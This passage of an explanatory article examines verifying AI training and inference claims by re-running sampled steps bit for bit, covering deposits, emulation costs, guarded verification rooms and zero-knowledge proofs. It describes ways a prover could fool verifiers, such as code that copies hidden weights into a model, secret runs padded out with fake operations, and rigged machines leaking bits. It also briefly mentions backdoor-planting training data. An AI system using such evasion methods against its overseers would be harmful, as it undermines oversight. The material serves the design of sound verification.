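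They make up for the low probability with a deposit that the provider loses if it fails a check. By their calculation, the deposit has to be about $493 if the committee checks 5% of the steps in 2,000-step segments, and about $2,436 if it checks 1%. That can deter a cloud company that would cheat to save money. It's much harder to set a deposit for a government that expects a military advantage, although Cankaya applies similar reasoning to treaties and argues that a state that wants to stay undetected will not cheat if the chance of detection times the loss from being caught exceeds the gain.

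### Costs that the formula leaves out

A verifier who allows a tolerance also has to calibrate it. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, re-running ten segments of a small network's training took less than a second, but the whole verification used 1.5 to 2.3 times the resources needed to train the network again. Most of those resources went to a training run the verifier did for calibration, which an exact comparison does not need.

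Idle hardware is another expense. If a run used 10,000 chips for 90 days, re-running 1% of it would take 10,000 chips less than a day, so a verifier who bought a cluster of that size for one audit would hardly use it. Sharing the cluster among many audits or borrowing the prover's chips would help, but with borrowing, the prover loses income while the chips are unavailable, and the verifier has to make sure that nothing is hidden on them. Cankaya estimates that overwriting all the working memory of a group of servers with random data, to prove that it holds nothing else, would take tens of minutes, and that overwriting their built-in disks would take hours.

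False alarms, whether from a tight tolerance or a faulty chip, waste time and erode trust. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every technical error as a violation, but that a cheat could pass off violations as errors if the verifier excused them. The draft asks both sides to agree beforehand on a series of steps, each disclosing more than the last, that end in a finding of either malfunction or malice. The steps themselves are still an open question.

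### Cankaya's estimate for inference

In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya argues that random sampling makes emulation on ordinary processors affordable. The estimate is for inference. It starts from a common approximation, in which a forward pass takes two operations per active weight and token:

operations = 2 × active weights × sequences × tokens per sequence

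For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, checking 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens takes about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. Spread over a day, that is 44 trillion operations per second. A large AMD server processor can do 27 trillion per second at its peak, and Cankaya assumes it sustains 60% of that, so three processors would be enough. The pessimistic case has ten times as many requests, each of 100,000 tokens, and Cankaya estimates that it would need about 275 processors. That estimate seems to use the peak speed. At 60% of peak, it would be about 460.

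All these numbers are for ordinary arithmetic. Cankaya says that emulating the order of addition would probably multiply them by at least ten. A tenfold increase would mean about 30 processors in the smaller case and 4,600 in the larger.

The factor of ten is the weak point because it is assumed rather than measured. It implies that a server processor can emulate about 1.6 trillion operations per second. The CPU program of Badash and colleagues performed fewer than 3 billion, about one six-hundredth as many. At that speed, the smaller audit would need about 16,000 processors. Their program was not optimized and ran on a much smaller chip, so a good emulator could come far closer to Cankaya's figure. Baker and colleagues report an expert's estimate that emulating AI chips costs about 10,000 times as much as using them, which would make emulation practical only at very small scales.

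The table applies these speeds to 3,000 of 300,000 training steps. The second and fourth rows compare one processor with one H100 running at the matrix multiplication speed that Gond and colleagues measured. Training rarely keeps a GPU that busy, so the real ratios would be somewhat lower.

| How the verifier re-runs the steps | Approximate s | Cost of 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| The prover's type of chip | 1 | 1% of the run |
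| Emulation at Cankaya's assumed speed | 325 | 3 runs |
| Emulation, expert's estimate | 10,000 | 100 runs |
| Emulation with the program of Badash and colleagues | 180,000 | 1,800 runs |

Training is also harder to sample than inference because its smallest natural unit is much larger. A verifier can check a single inference request, but a training step covers millions of tokens. Each token also takes about three times as much arithmetic, since the backward pass needs roughly twice as much as the forward pass. With 100 billion active weights and Open-1B's 4.7 million tokens per step, a single step takes about 2.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, nearly three quarters as many as Cankaya's smaller audit. Emulating 3,000 such steps would occupy about 60,000 server processors for a day, even at the speed Cankaya assumes.

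It therefore makes sense to re-run steps on real chips and use emulation only for single operations, such as the one a dispute has been narrowed down to.

### One step on thousands of chips

To reproduce the prover's results bit for bit, the verifier has to add the gradients from all the chips in the same order as the prover's cluster did. It may not need as many chips. A smaller cluster can work through the original chips' shares of the work one after another, keeping every matrix the same shape, and then combine the results in the recorded order. This takes longer but uses about the same amount of computing, and it needs special software.

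The verifier can also check smaller pieces of the computation. If the prover commits to the gradient that each group of chips contributed, the verifier can re-run one group's share and check the final addition separately. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier could reduce costs by copying just one pod, a closely connected group of the prover's chips. They also describe re-running single kernels, for which devices that record the traffic between chips would supply the inputs and outputs.

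*Trusting What You Cannot See* applies the same idea within a model during fine-tuning. Recording every layer's inputs and outputs at every step would take too much storage, so the method divides training into blocks of several layers and several steps and records only the values that cross block boundaries. One block's output is the next block's input, so the prover stores and hashes it once. A verifier can repeat one block without running the rest of the model. Like longer segments, larger blocks save storage but require more computation per check.

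The scale of training also makes monitoring devices harder to use. For inference, Cankaya proposes putting network taps, which copy or fingerprint the data on a cable, around groups of a few hundred chips. Little more than text and model files has to cross that boundary. In training, the chips constantly exchange gradients, so the boundary might have to enclose the whole cluster. The alternative is to tap the fast internal links. Baker and colleagues calculate that a tap on links carrying 100 gigabytes to 1 terabyte per second would fill a 1-terabyte drive in about ten seconds or less, so it could keep only a random sample of the data.

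### Checking secret weights and data

Re-execution requires the weights, data and code, which a developer will not hand to a rival. In the main proposals, the prover first hands over only cryptographic commitments, such as hashes, and the re-run takes place in a guarded room that lets out little more than a verdict. The proposals differ on who owns the room and which chips to trust.

Baker and colleagues propose a small "trusted cluster" in which the verifier supplies and operates the computers, while the prover controls the space around them and everything that leaves it. Baker and colleagues treat re-execution, combined with sensors that measure power use and other signals, as one of six largely separate layers of verification. Other layers rely on security features inside AI chips, on network taps, or on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies.

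Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), prefer a neutral data centre that the parties build, inspect and guard together. The prover's chips produce commitments while they work. The prover later sends the encrypted data to the neutral site, which checks that the data match the commitments and runs the agreed tests. The commitments could come from confidential computing, a security feature that some AI chips already have, or from new devices in the network. Harack and colleagues conclude that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computations today, but five years of serious effort would probably make it possible. Nobody yet knows how difficult or expensive the network devices would be at scale, and the neutral data centre still needs a realistic plan.

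Cankaya's draft keeps the room where the work is repeated inside the prover's own building, so that no secret leaves the building, even in encrypted form. At least three sets of computers repeat the work, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party, and nothing leaves the room unless their verdicts agree. Rounding matters most here, because the verdicts would constantly differ if honest machines with different chips produced different bits. The draft therefore requires the prover to avoid atomic adds and to record everything that affects the order of addition.

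Disagreement could also leak secrets, because a malicious computer in the room could fail on purpose and reveal one bit about the data to its owner each time. Cankaya wants the parties to agree on a maximum number of faults, after which they investigate. Frequent rounding mismatches would use up that allowance and make deliberate failures harder to detect.

The verifier may have to use chips it doesn't trust, because only the prover's country makes them. Cankaya proposes using a simple, trusted device to give the fast chip the inputs but not the prover's claimed result. The device then compares the chip's output with the claimed result itself. Without access to that result, a rigged chip can't fake a match and has to do the computation.

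Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation is correct without revealing the data, would make the guarded room unnecessary. Cankaya treats them as a second option because they are still slow. One system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove a single forward pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. The same GPU could compute that pass in well under a second. The proofs also work with whole numbers, and reproducing a chip's exact rounding inside a proof is an unsolved problem.

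### From a match to an honest claim

Suppose a prover claims to have trained a model on certain data, with a certain amount of computing, and to have trained nothing else. The verifier re-runs 3,000 steps, and every hash matches. For the claim to follow, all of these have to be true:

1. The verifier's computers worked correctly and the prover could not influence them.
2. The prover committed to the record before anyone chose the steps.
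3. The steps that nobody re-ran are genuine too.
4. The recorded code carries out ordinary training.
5. The recorded data are what the prover says they are.
6. The run began from random weights, or from a model with a verified history.
7. The record includes everything that the prover's chips did.
8. The model in use is the one at the end of the record.

Given the first two, a match is very strong evidence that, for the steps that were re-run, the recorded weights, data and code produce exactly the recorded result. The sampling formula extends this to the rest of the run, but only up to a limit. For example, 300 false steps would still have a 5% chance of escaping 3,000 checks. With Open-1B's batches, those steps would contain 1.4 billion tokens.

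The premise about the code is easy to overlook. Baker and colleagues describe a prover who hides finished weights in the training data and submits a program that copies them into the model. Every re-run would match perfectly, since the program really does produce those weights. They suggest requiring the code to have the form of gradient descent:

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + u(g₁, …, gᵢ)

where W stands for the weights, g for the gradients and u for an update rule short enough to inspect. The verifier could run each part of the program in isolation and replace the backward pass with one it knows to be correct. The prover would then have to hide any trick in the forward pass or the loss, where the verifier could concentrate its search.

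Reproducing a training step exactly does not show that its data was legitimate. The verifier will get the same bits even if the developer trained on stolen text, another company's model outputs or examples that plant a backdoor. The record does make the data available for inspection. Liu and Sharma's certificates let a verifier check whether a particular passage was part of training, which could show that a developer had trained on test questions, but the verifier has to know which passages to check. Baker and colleagues suggest tracing a random sample of the data to its source and having an AI model look for anything suspicious, but a source can also be compromised.

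The verifier can check the starting point of training by regenerating the first weights from a seed, and can use a hash of the deployed model to tie it to the last checkpoint. The verifier must also confirm that the servers run that model, which requires separate checks of inference.

The hardest assumption to verify is that the record is complete. A prover could keep a flawless record of one run and secretly train a second model on other chips, or on the same chips at night, and re-running steps from the recorded run would not reveal it, however many matched. Baker and colleagues propose using power meters and similar sensors to estimate how much computing the chips did, then comparing the total with the declared work. The estimate is rough, because a program can use anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of a chip's capacity. A prover could also account for the hours spent on a secret run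 by padding the record with useless operations that it never ran, or by declaring the same work twice.

Bit-exact re-execution helps a little here, since it can confirm the batch size and the division of work, and so how busy the declared job kept the chips. But if the sensors are accurate only to within 5%, a prover can hide a run one-twentieth the size of the declared work, even if the re-run matches the declared work exactly. Baker and colleagues accept that such methods suit agreements where a small share of undeclared computing is tolerable. The sensors would miss any chips in a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about, so finding those chips depends on tracking them from the factory, and on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.
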